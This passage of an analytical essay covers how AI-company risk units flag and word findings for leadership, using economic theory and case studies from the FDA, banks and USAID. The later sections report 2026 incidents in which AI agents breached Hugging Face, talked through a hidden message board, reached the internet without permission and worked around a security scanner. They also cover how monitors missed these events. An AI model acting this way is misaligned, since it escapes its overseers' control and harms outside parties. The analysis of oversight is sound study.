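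Reports also tend to pass through other people. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a junior official who reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports for selfish reasons, but this reduces the junior official's incentive to exaggerate. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better with this arrangement than by delegating. Routing a cautious team's findings through a head of research who favours launching could therefore improve what leadership learns. But the result depends on a particular pattern of filtering, and a head of research who simply withholds bad news would not produce it.

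Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which one division honestly reports its conclusions, but not the underlying observations, and another division accepts those conclusions. The informed division then gets the decision it wants, regardless of which division has formal authority. Together, these results support delegating a decision to a risk unit when the decision is a matter of degree, the unit knows much more than leadership, and the two disagree only mildly. They are not a general case for stop authority.

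Leadership can also give an adviser control of just one part of a decision. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) found that sharing control can improve the adviser's communication when the two activities being decided are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, but worsens it when they are substitutes. Monitoring a released model for misuse is more valuable the more widely the company releases it, so a risk unit that ran the monitoring might report more candidly on how wide the release should be. The same might not hold for a unit that controlled a safeguard the company could use instead of a narrower release.

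### Findings that leadership can check

Someone can ask to see the logs behind a test score, so test scores are not pure cheap talk. A different branch of theory assumes senders can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has data about a product and a buyer who knows he wants a sale. If the buyer can detect when he is holding something back, she assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything that matters to her decision.

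A launch team that wants its AI model to look safe is in the salesman's position. Suppose a test grades danger from 1 to 5, each grade is equally likely, and the team stays silent about grades 3, 4 and 5. Leadership then treats silence as a 4, the average of the three. A team with a grade of 3 would rather disclose it than let leadership assume a 4. Silence then implies an average of 4.5, so a team with a grade of 4 discloses too. Only a team with a grade of 5 stays silent, so leadership can infer the grade from the silence.

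To interpret a risk unit's silence correctly, leadership has to know what the unit wants. A unit that favours caution will report an alarming result, so leadership should find its silence reassuring. But if the unit's staff fear for their careers and want the model to look safe, they may be withholding such a result, and leadership should find the same silence alarming.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. A launch-readiness slide with room for one result has the same effect. Leadership can allow for the selection, but it still can't tell what the omitted results were.

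Milgrom's main result holds only if leadership knows that there is something to disclose. He suggested that others study a salesman whose stock of data the buyer can't verify. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a similar problem to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. In Dye's theory, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

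Suppose the results of an extra test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more danger, and leadership thinks there is a 75% chance that the launch team ran it. The team discloses any result below 0.667 and hides the rest. Half of all silences then come from teams that ran no test, with an average danger of 0.5, and half from teams hiding a result, with an average of 0.833. Leadership's best estimate after a silence is therefore 0.667, so a team with a worse result gains by keeping quiet. The team hides only results above 0.833 if leadership is 96% sure that it ran the test, and hides nothing if leadership is certain.

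Severe findings are again the ones that leadership can't tell apart, although this time the sender wants less caution rather than more. But giving leadership a list of every test that staff planned and ran would be a simpler remedy than changing who decides, and it would move the company from Dye's situation towards Milgrom's. In the earlier case of the 40 hacking tasks, leadership could then ask for the result of the second run, provided the team had planned one.

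### Yes men

In these theories the adviser wants something different from the boss. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that reports can be distorted without any such disagreement. A firm has to motivate its workers, but often it cannot measure their work directly and relies on a supervisor's judgement. The supervisor judges a report partly by whether it agrees with what she already believes, so a worker who has some idea of her opinion shades his report towards it.

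Suppose a head of research puts a new model's danger at about 0.2. An analyst who respects her finds 0.6 but reports 0.4. She treats his report as an independent finding and averages it with her own view to get 0.3. If he had honestly reported 0.6, she would have reached 0.4. She has counted her own opinion twice, and both of them may think that the evidence supports her.

A yes man shifts his reports toward what his boss already believes, so one who works for a worried boss exaggerates danger. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay and accept less effort in return for more honest reports. Conformity also tends to centralise decisions, because bosses gain less from consulting people who repeat their views. This suggests that executives who have already formed a view on a launch should not decide the risk unit's pay and promotions. If the company could measure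 the accuracy of past warnings, a bonus based on it would be better than one based on a manager's impression.

Advisers may also change which remedy they propose. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser compares several projects for a boss who can also reject them all. He shares her preferences, except that he gives no weight to the value she gets from rejecting everything. When that value is moderate, he tends to recommend projects that look better to her, even when another project would be better for both of them. A risk unit choosing among safeguards is in a similar position, because leadership can reject them all and launch as planned. The unit may propose a filter that leadership will accept, even when a delay would be better for everyone. OpenAI expects its advisory group to keep proposals targeted and undisruptive, which also favors proposals like the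 filter over a delay.

### How well the assumptions fit a company

The standard case involves one report and one decision, but a risk unit and its leadership deal with each other repeatedly, so leadership can reward honesty with trust. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines repeated dealings, restricted to arrangements that the two sides would not agree to abandon partway through. In these arrangements, truth-telling creates gains, but most of them go to the receiver of the advice. A risk unit would therefore gain less from a candid relationship than its leadership would.

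Trust also takes time to build. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, a member of OpenAI's advisory group would see about three releases in a one-year term. Leadership also rarely finds out whether a warning was right, because if it ignores the warning and nothing happens, the danger may have been small or the company may have been lucky.

**Partly checkable results.** *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and hard evidence, where misreporting is possible but costly. Most evaluation reports probably fit this description. An analyst could hardly change 18 successes to 28 without someone noticing, but few executives could check the judgement that "the model gives little real help to an attacker". Distortion is therefore likely to appear mainly in the interpretation and stated confidence, while the scores stay mostly accurate.

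The theory also assumes that the unit knows the danger exactly. In practice its tests are noisy, so a sensible unit makes less extreme estimates, which makes a given bias more harmful. If the estimates spread over only half the scale, a bias of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.1 on the full scale, and the number of usable categories drops from three to two. Better tests would therefore give leadership a more accurate finding and also let it believe a more detailed report of that finding.

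Career concerns are a bigger problem for the standard case, because they can reverse the unit's bias. An evaluator may want the company to be more cautious but also want to avoid trouble that could hurt their career. Leadership doesn't know which motive is stronger in a given report, so it can't correct for bias by discounting every report by the same amount. The standard case also assumes that talk is cheap, meaning that speaking does the speaker no direct harm, so it leaves out an evaluator's choice between flagging a finding at personal risk and staying quiet.

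Board members may see a risk unit's report, colleagues will hear about it, and parts of it may end up in a system card. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) adds witnesses to the standard case and finds that they can increase the sender's effective bias. In one of its examples, a bias of *δ* becomes *δ* + *δ*². A bias of 0.08 would grow to about 0.086, just enough to reduce the usable categories from three to two. A unit might therefore write more plainly in a private memo to the chief executive than in a widely circulated document, though a private memo is easier to ignore.

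More senders do not always help either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when others are also reporting, each sender reveals more if hiding or falsifying information is costly, but less if disclosing evidence is costly. In the second case, adding senders can leave the receiver worse off. For example, an overworked internal team might leave a laborious write-up to an outside evaluator who has the same reason to leave it to the team.

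### Predictions that evidence can test

Few of these theories are about risk units specifically, so the predictions below come from applying them to such units. Evidence from banks, hospitals or space agencies can support or weaken each prediction.

| Prediction | Theory behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports get coarser as a unit and its leadership disagree more about caution | Crawford and Sobel | Units at odds with leadership write reports as detailed as those of other units, and leadership acts on the detail |
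| Cautious units separate mild risks better than severe ones | Crawford and Sobel | Leadership responds differently to different grades of severe risk |
| Stop authority changes decisions about the strength of safeguards more than yes-or-no decisions | Dessein; Garfagnini and colleagues | Units that gain stop authority mainly change which projects go ahead |
| Bad results go missing mostly where leadership can't tell whether anyone ran the test | Milgrom; Dye | A compulsory register of tests brings no extra bad results to light |
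| Reports lean towards the boss's known opinion, especially where her judgement determines pay | Prendergast | Reports are the same whether or not staff know her opinion |

The prediction about stop authority assumes that the unit has the same information whether or not it has that authority. But people may tell the unit less if it has more power over them, so the prediction could fail for a reason unrelated to advice.

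When a risk unit is more cautious than its boss, Crawford and Sobel's theory gives it a reason to use alarming language to persuade the boss to be more careful, while Prendergast's gives it a reason to soften its language to please the boss. Successive drafts of the same report could show which motive is stronger.

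## Which findings are flagged

A risk unit decides whether to flag a finding before it decides how to word it. The finding is usually still uncertain at that point, and a false alarm makes the unit's next flag less believable. The unit therefore needs a threshold below which it does not flag a finding.

A simple rule gives an idea of where the bar might sit. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms at a real company. The unit flags a finding when

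*p*(*aH* + *L*) > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is real, *a* is the chance that leadership acts on a flag, and *H* is the harm that acting would prevent. *L* is the blame the unit would face for staying silent about a real danger, and *c* is the credibility it loses by flagging. The unit therefore flags a finding only when *p* exceeds *c*/(*aH* + *L*). In the table, *H* is 100 and *c* is 5.

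| Chance that leadership acts (*a*) | Blame for a silent miss (*L*) | The unit flags when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 80 | 6.25% |

A risk unit flags fewer findings when it expects leadership to ignore them, but fear of blame makes it flag more. A unit that expects both will flag about as often as one whose leadership listens, so the number of flags is weak evidence of whether anyone acts on them. In the last row, leadership ignores every flag, but the unit keeps flagging to protect itself.

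Whether a unit's bar for flagging is too high or too low depends on how much it costs the company to investigate a flag. Suppose an investigation costs a tenth as much as the harm would, and always averts the harm if the finding is real. The company should then want to hear about any finding with more than a 10% chance of being real, so a 25% bar is too high and a 5% bar is too low.

The second problem may be harder to escape, because staff who fear blame keep sending false alarms even after leadership has stopped listening because of them. A unit that flags rarely at least sends more reliable warnings, and leadership could start listening again if it ever learns that those warnings were right.

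### The drug safety office and Vioxx

The Office of Drug Safety at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was a risk unit with escalation-only authority that looked for harm from medicines already on sale. It could recommend a new warning or a withdrawal, but the Office of New Drugs, which had approved the medicine, made the decision. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the safety office as primarily a consultant.

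The arrangement became a public issue because of Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Some of the gap might have come from naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA added the cardiovascular findings to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo.

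David Graham, an epidemiologist who was an associate director of the drug safety office, testified to the Senate that November. He had led a study of 1.4 million patients in California, which found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. He said that before he presented it at a conference in August 2004, managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting. According to Graham, an official in the Office of New Drugs argued that the conclusions should change because the agency was not considering a warning against high doses. This reasoning was backwards, because the study was evidence about whether the agency should issue a warning.

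Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. FDA managers disputed the estimate, and Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the Office of New Drugs, defended the agency's record at the same hearing.

A similar dispute arose over antidepressants the same year. Andrew Mosholder, another epidemiologist in the drug safety office, had concluded that the drugs increased suicidal behaviour in children. His superiors thought the data too unreliable and did not let him present that conclusion to an advisory committee in February. A reanalysis that the FDA commissioned from Columbia University later supported his conclusion, and in October the agency ordered its strongest type of warning.

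Graham and Mosholder both flagged their findings, even though they could expect resistance. Their cases are good evidence that warnings can stall above a risk unit, but poor evidence that its staff keep quiet when leadership is unlikely to act. The rule can explain why they spoke up only if *L* includes how much people would blame themselves for having stayed silent.

The GAO's findings about the FDA as an organisation are more useful here than the individual disputes. The GAO studied how the FDA had handled four other drugs, Arava, Baycol, Bextra and Propulsid, and interviewed staff from the drug safety office and the Office of New Drugs. The drug safety office did not systematically track its staff's recommendations or what the Office of New Drugs did about them, and its staff did not always learn the outcome. A unit in that position can't estimate *a* or tell whether a memo was considered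 and refused or never read.

The FDA also had no criteria for which safety action to take, or when, so each recommendation was open to argument between two unequal offices. In 2005 the drug safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million, while the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million. Fees from drug companies, which came with deadlines for reviewing new drugs, paid for more than half of the larger office's spending. The safety office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years. Its staff had presented analyses at some advisory committee meetings, but the Office of New Drugs, which organised the meetings, had excluded them from others.

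The GAO did not judge whether the FDA's scientific decisions were right, and warned against generalising from four drugs. It found that nobody had used the FDA's formal procedures for resolving disputes over drug safety. Staff may have settled their differences informally, or doubted that the procedures were independent enough to be worth using.

Surveys suggest that at least some FDA staff felt pressure. In late 2002 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department surveyed the agency's drug reviewers. Of the roughly 400 who replied, 18% had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations, and about two-thirds were less than fully confident in how the agency monitored drugs already on sale. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed scientists across the FDA. More than a third of those who replied said they could not raise public health concerns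 even inside the agency without fearing retaliation. But only about one in six scientists replied, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

In May 2007 the GAO was still calling for changes in its testimony *Drug Safety* (2007). That September Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which let the FDA require manufacturers to run safety studies after approval and to change a label when new risks emerged. The act also barred managers from altering a scientist's finished review of a drug application. When the FDA approved certain new drugs, it had to publish a summary of disagreements within the review team and how it had resolved them.

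Congress did not create the separate drug safety centre that Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd had proposed, so safety staff still had to persuade someone else to act. But persuading them now achieved more, because the FDA could order label changes that it previously had to negotiate. In the rule's terms, *a* can rise because leadership has gained power to act, even if it is no more willing to listen.

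### Reports that banks file to protect themselves

Banks are the standard example of flagging too much. An American bank that suspects money laundering must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank can close the customer's account, but only the authorities can investigate the crime, and they are free to ignore the report. A bank that fails to report can be fined heavily, while a useless report takes little more than staff time, so in the rule's terms *L* is large and *c* is small.

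Banks filed about 163,000 of these reports in 2000 and about 523,000 in 2005. Congress tightened the law after the attacks of September 2001, and regulators imposed some large fines, including $25 million on Riggs Bank in 2004. In fiscal year 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports from banks and other financial businesses.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how fines can make banks' reports of suspicious transactions less useful. In the model, a bank monitors transactions, gets a rough indication of whether each one is criminal, and decides which to report. The government can investigate only some transactions and uses the reports to choose them. It fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report.

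The bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent, so a higher fine leads it to report transactions that are less suspicious. When the fine is very low, the bank has no reason to monitor or report anything. When it is very high, the bank reports everything, which helps the government choose its targets no more than reporting nothing would. The most useful fine is between these extremes.

A made-up example shows how quickly the value can fall. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions and investigators can examine 20. Of the 20 transactions the bank considers highly suspicious, 10 are criminal. Of the 80 it considers mildly suspicious, 8 are criminal, and of the other 900, 9 are.

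| What the bank reports | Criminal transactions among the reports | Number that investigators can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 most suspicious | 10 | 10 |
| Those and the 80 mildly suspicious | 18 | 3.6 |
| All 1,000 | 27 | 0.5 |

The loss depends on the reports looking alike. If the bank ranked them, investigators could start at the top and find the same ten criminal transactions no matter how many reports the bank filed. But a bank that fears blame has reason to avoid ranking, because having ranked a transaction low would look bad if it proved criminal.

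Takáts found the American evidence consistent with the model, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would raise *c*. An AI company could similarly limit the number of urgent flags its risk unit can raise for each release. But a unit that had used up its flags would have to withhold the next problem or report it as routine.

Evidence on how much investigators use the reports is mixed. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 banks said that in 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. But banks would like to file fewer reports, and investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A search for a name can also make an old report useful years after it was filed. In a 2020 report,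 the GAO estimated that about 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports that banks must file, including suspicious activity reports, in their investigations.

A risk unit's warnings about a launch next week don't have a later use, as warnings in banking do. Flooding leadership with weak warnings is therefore probably worse in an AI company than in banking, unless the company keeps the warnings in a form that staff can search later.

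### Tests that nobody runs

The flagging rule applies only once there is a finding, and a risk unit's earlier choices affect whether there is one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and one demanding test would show whether it does. Ignoring blame, the unit's expected gain from the test is 10% of (*aH* − *c*), which is 8.5 when *a* is 0.9 and 1.5 when *a* is 0.2. If the test uses time and goodwill worth 3 to the unit, the unit runs it only if leadership tends to listen.

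Blaming the unit for not reporting findings doesn't solve the problem of missing tests, because a unit that hasn't run a test has no result to report. It may even discourage testing, since the unit could be blamed for staying silent about an ambiguous result. To encourage testing, a company has to hold the unit responsible for failing to test, which requires agreeing beforehand on what it should test, how thoroughly and when.

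The companies' frameworks cover part of this. According to METR's comparison, they call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, and they address when and how often to run them. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 required staff to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Staff also had to train the model further to bring those abilities out, and test it with and without safeguards.

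A schedule tied to computing power removes one opportunity for delay, because evaluators can start without asking permission. But it can miss abilities that come from better training methods or tools rather than more computing power, unless it uses a measure of "effective" computing power that accounts for them. A schedule tied to public release has a worse gap, since it sets no date for testing a model that the company intends to keep for its own research. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, which includes early tests but leaves staff to choose when to run them.

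OpenAI's staff investigated one of Astra's test results further than they had to. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. The evaluators suspected that the answers had been in its training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, instead of simply discounting the score. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

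In the earlier hypothetical case, contaminated tasks gave a respectable reason to lower a score, whereas here contamination led to a better test. But by then OpenAI may already have announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, in which case it was too late to avoid raising the alarm.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had been communicating through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical report, describe several earlier signs of trouble.

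| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
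| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an outage | The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping evaluation runs, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Two groups had therefore come across the message board before 5 July, yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that day's incident did not know about it. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests, and the breach of Hugging Face began within a week.

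It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the team that saw the activity in May told anyone above it. If it did not, the team may have thought that *H* in the rule was small, since OpenAI says that nobody at the time understood what the message board implied for containing its models or keeping them aligned. This explanation fits at least as well as fear of leadership's reaction, for which there is no evidence. Staff can fail to flag something because they misjudge it, even when leadership would have listened.

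The June decision fits the theory of escalation-only authority even less well. A monitoring tool raised an alert, responders investigated it, and on-call staff chose to let the evaluation continue. There is no sign that leadership refused their advice. The authority to stop the evaluation would not have helped if the people holding it had made the same judgement. The May observation and the June alert pointed to the same problem, so the company needed someone who would see both.

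That kind of connection may depend on how a company divides its risk staff. When OpenAI denied having disbanded its preparedness team, it said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026) had argued in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now had the whole picture. If that is right, Jain's office has to connect warnings from different fields. The message board was a difficult case for any such division of staff because it was a sign of misbehaving models but first looked like a fault in shared software.

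OpenAI also had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused monitoring on frontier training runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

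Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the signals from May and June and the decisions staff made about them. OpenAI was still reasonably frank. It wrote in the technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, and in its own summary that they "should" have.

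OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Monitoring now covers all training and evaluation involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November it covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

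### Thresholds and defaults

A capability threshold specifies in advance which results matter. If 20 successes out of 40 hacking tasks trigger stronger safeguards, an evaluator who records 22 doesn't have to guess whether leadership will care. The evaluator risks little credibility by flagging the result, because leadership approved the rule and would have to break it to ignore the flag. In the illustration, if *c* falls from 5 to 1 and *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the bar for flagging drops from 25% to about 1%.

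A company can go further and commit to act whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 30% chance that it has. The company then delays the launch until the people who want to proceed find evidence that the model is not dangerous, whereas the launch would go ahead if the evaluators had to show that it is.

OpenAI adopted the same approach to alerts after the breach. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff from safety, security and research have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the on-call staff in June might have had to justify letting the evaluation run, if the alert had counted as severe enough.

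The wording of thresholds still leaves room for discretion over what gets flagged. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. No test score can settle how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

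Ruling out an ability also requires judgement. No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks it, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If launches are repeatedly delayed, there will be pressure to accept more doubt or to classify fewer alerts as severe. A firm default moves the argument to these earlier choices, where fewer people are likely to notice it.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

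On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

This was an expensive finding about a flagship product, and it became public within a day. If escalation-only authority always raised the standard of evidence for flagging, the evaluators might have waited for firmer evidence, or OpenAI might have told them to gather more. The precautionary wording probably helped, because the evaluators did not have to prove that Astra had crossed the threshold before the company acted.

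On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence included expert-led tests in which the model broke through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. While Astra was still a model that might be Critical, OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards before it had to declare that the threshold applied.

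The assessments may have taken that long, in which case the early warning gave OpenAI a useful head start. Leadership may instead have preferred not to confirm the finding until it had a response. The dates fit both explanations, and OpenAI did restrict its work on Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, citing both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra assessment as reasons. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. In a separate case described in July, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents including one in which the model deliberately worked around a security scanner.

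A second training pause began in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, though it was supposed to have no live internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

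The safety case worked much like a threshold fixed in advance. Staff only had to point out that an assumption behind the decision to train had proved false, without having to show that the agent had done serious harm or was likely to. In May, agents reaching the internet without permission had not been enough to stop the work, but in September one agent's access led to a pause across the company's most capable models.

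These decisions are evidence against the strong claim that a company will suppress costly findings if its risk unit cannot stop anything. OpenAI's leadership kept the final say throughout, and the company still accepted delays to its most important work. The decisions are consistent with a weaker claim, that staff flag only more serious findings when they expect leadership to ignore them. By August, OpenAI had suffered a public breach and outsiders were watching closely, so staff could expect leadership to act on a warning and could expect blame if they withheld one. The weaker claim predicts many flags under those conditions.

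It is also hard to tell how much credit a risk unit deserves. The August announcements do not disclose who first raised the concern about Astra, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pauses, or whether anyone argued against them. The pauses would be a real test of escalation-only authority only if leadership accepted unwelcome advice, and it may have reached the same view before the advice arrived.

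## How findings are worded on the way up

After a risk unit decides to flag a finding, several people may revise the text before leadership reads it, and small changes in wording can affect what happens next. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Saying that early tests had not confirmed such capabilities might have been just as accurate, but nobody would have had to act on it.

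### Four changes to one result

Suppose a company tests whether a new model helps people with no biology training plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. It gives 40 volunteers the model with its safeguards switched off, and 24 (60%) write a plan that experts consider workable. Another 40 volunteers have only a search engine, and 12 (30%) succeed. In an earlier test of the model the company already sells, 22 of 40 volunteers (55%) succeeded. Separately, ten testers try to get past the new model's safeguards, and three succeed within an hour.

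In their first draft, the evaluators write, "The model doubles a novice's chance of success, and three of ten testers got past its safeguards within an hour." Four kinds of change could weaken this statement before it reaches leadership.

| Change | What leadership reads | What leadership misses |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The model doubles a novice's chance of success." | The safeguards failed against three of ten testers |
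| Softer wording | "The model gives novices some help under test conditions, and some testers got past its safeguards." | The size of both problems |
| More favourable comparison | "Novices did about as well as with our current model (60% against 55%)." | Novices did half as well with a search engine |
| Moving the finding | "Appendix F contains the full biology results." | Everything, unless someone opens the appendix |

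All four versions are true. An executive who asked the right question would get an honest answer, but these sentences give her little reason to ask.

The favourable comparison, with the current model, is the hardest to object to because it may be the right one. The current model is a sensible baseline if leadership wants to know how much the launch would add to the risk from models already on sale. But if five successive models each add five percentage points, the figure for novices rises from 35% to 60% while every report describes a small increase. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model significantly increases an existing risk, so the choice of baseline could decide whether a model reaches it.

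Moving a finding damages the record least, but it can still keep the finding from the people who decide. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia space shuttle accident criticised a crowded briefing slide because senior managers could miss the danger it described. An AI company can also move a finding into a separate memo that the security team will read but the people who approve the launch may not.

### Edits that correct and edits that protect

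The evaluators' draft is also flawed, because "doubles" sounds more certain than the data allow. With 40 people in each group, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the true gap could be as small as 9 points or as large as 51. An editor who replaces "doubles" with the gap and its margin makes the sentence less alarming and more informative, while one who replaces it with "some help" makes it less alarming by removing information.

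Counting softened sentences therefore can't show whether an editor was correcting a report or protecting a launch. It helps to ask whether the editor would have made the same change to good news. If both groups had scored 30%, the margin of error would still have been about 20 points, and a finding of "no measurable help" would have needed the same caution.

The reason for an edit also helps show whether it is a correction or a protective edit. Corrections are based on the evidence, such as a small sample or a faulty test, while protective edits are based on how a reader will react. David Graham said an official wanted his Vioxx conclusions changed because the FDA was not considering a warning, which is a protective reason. Many edits have both kinds of reason. A lawyer might delete "doubles" because it would look bad in court, and a statistician might agree with the deletion on statistical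 grounds.

### Audits at the US aid agency

The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) audited American aid programmes abroad. Its reporting line to Congress gave the office more protection than a company's risk unit has. In 2014 The Washington Post obtained 12 of the office's draft audits from 2011 to 2013 and compared them with the final versions. The final versions left out more than 400 negative references, according to *New Report of IG Concealment*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

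Egyptian authorities had charged 16 American employees of nongovernmental organisations with operating illegally, and USAID secretly paid $4.6 million to free them. In May 2012 USAID's inspector general's office completed a confidential 21-page audit that questioned whether the payment was legal. Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014) recounts from the Post's reporting that someone then cut the audit to nine pages and removed critical findings. Eight current auditors and other employees spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retribution.

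The office moved some of the findings it removed from audits into "management letters", which went to senior USAID officials but generally not to the public. The draft of an audit in Pakistan stated that a $44 million programme meant to limit waste and fraud had wasted $32 million on fringe benefits, consultants and travel. The office put this in a confidential letter instead of the published audit.

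Michael Carroll, the acting inspector general, told Senator Tom Coburn that there was not enough causal evidence to prove the Pakistan programme ineffective. He added that the letter alerted managers to the matter without the extra time needed to rewrite the finding. The lack of causal evidence is a fair reason to delete a claim that the programme had failed, but the auditors did not need such evidence to report where the money went. An edit meant only to correct the finding would have removed that claim and kept the spending figures.

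USAID's leaders could still read the Pakistan finding, but most people who might have pressed them to act on it could not. Glenn Fine, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, told the Post that managers have more incentive to make changes when findings are public, and that he had used such letters only in emergencies. After the Post asked questions, Carroll's chief of staff said the agency had begun posting the letters on its website.

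The 400 deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. The 12 drafts were the ones the Post could get, probably from people who objected to the edits, so they may not be typical. Auditors also revise drafts for good reasons, for instance when the agency produces a missing document. The published count covers only negative references, so it leaves out any favourable ones that editors also cut. Still, editors who were only correcting mistakes would be unlikely to find 400 of them in 12 audits.

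The direction of the edits fits Prendergast's theory of yes men better than Crawford and Sobel's, which gives a cautious adviser reason to exaggerate. Some auditors told the Post that Carroll wanted to avoid controversy while he waited for the Senate to confirm him in the permanent job. He withdrew his nomination just before the story appeared. POGO listed four other inspector general offices accused of hiding or editing findings, all under acting heads at the time. It picked the examples itself, so they suggest a pattern but don't prove one.

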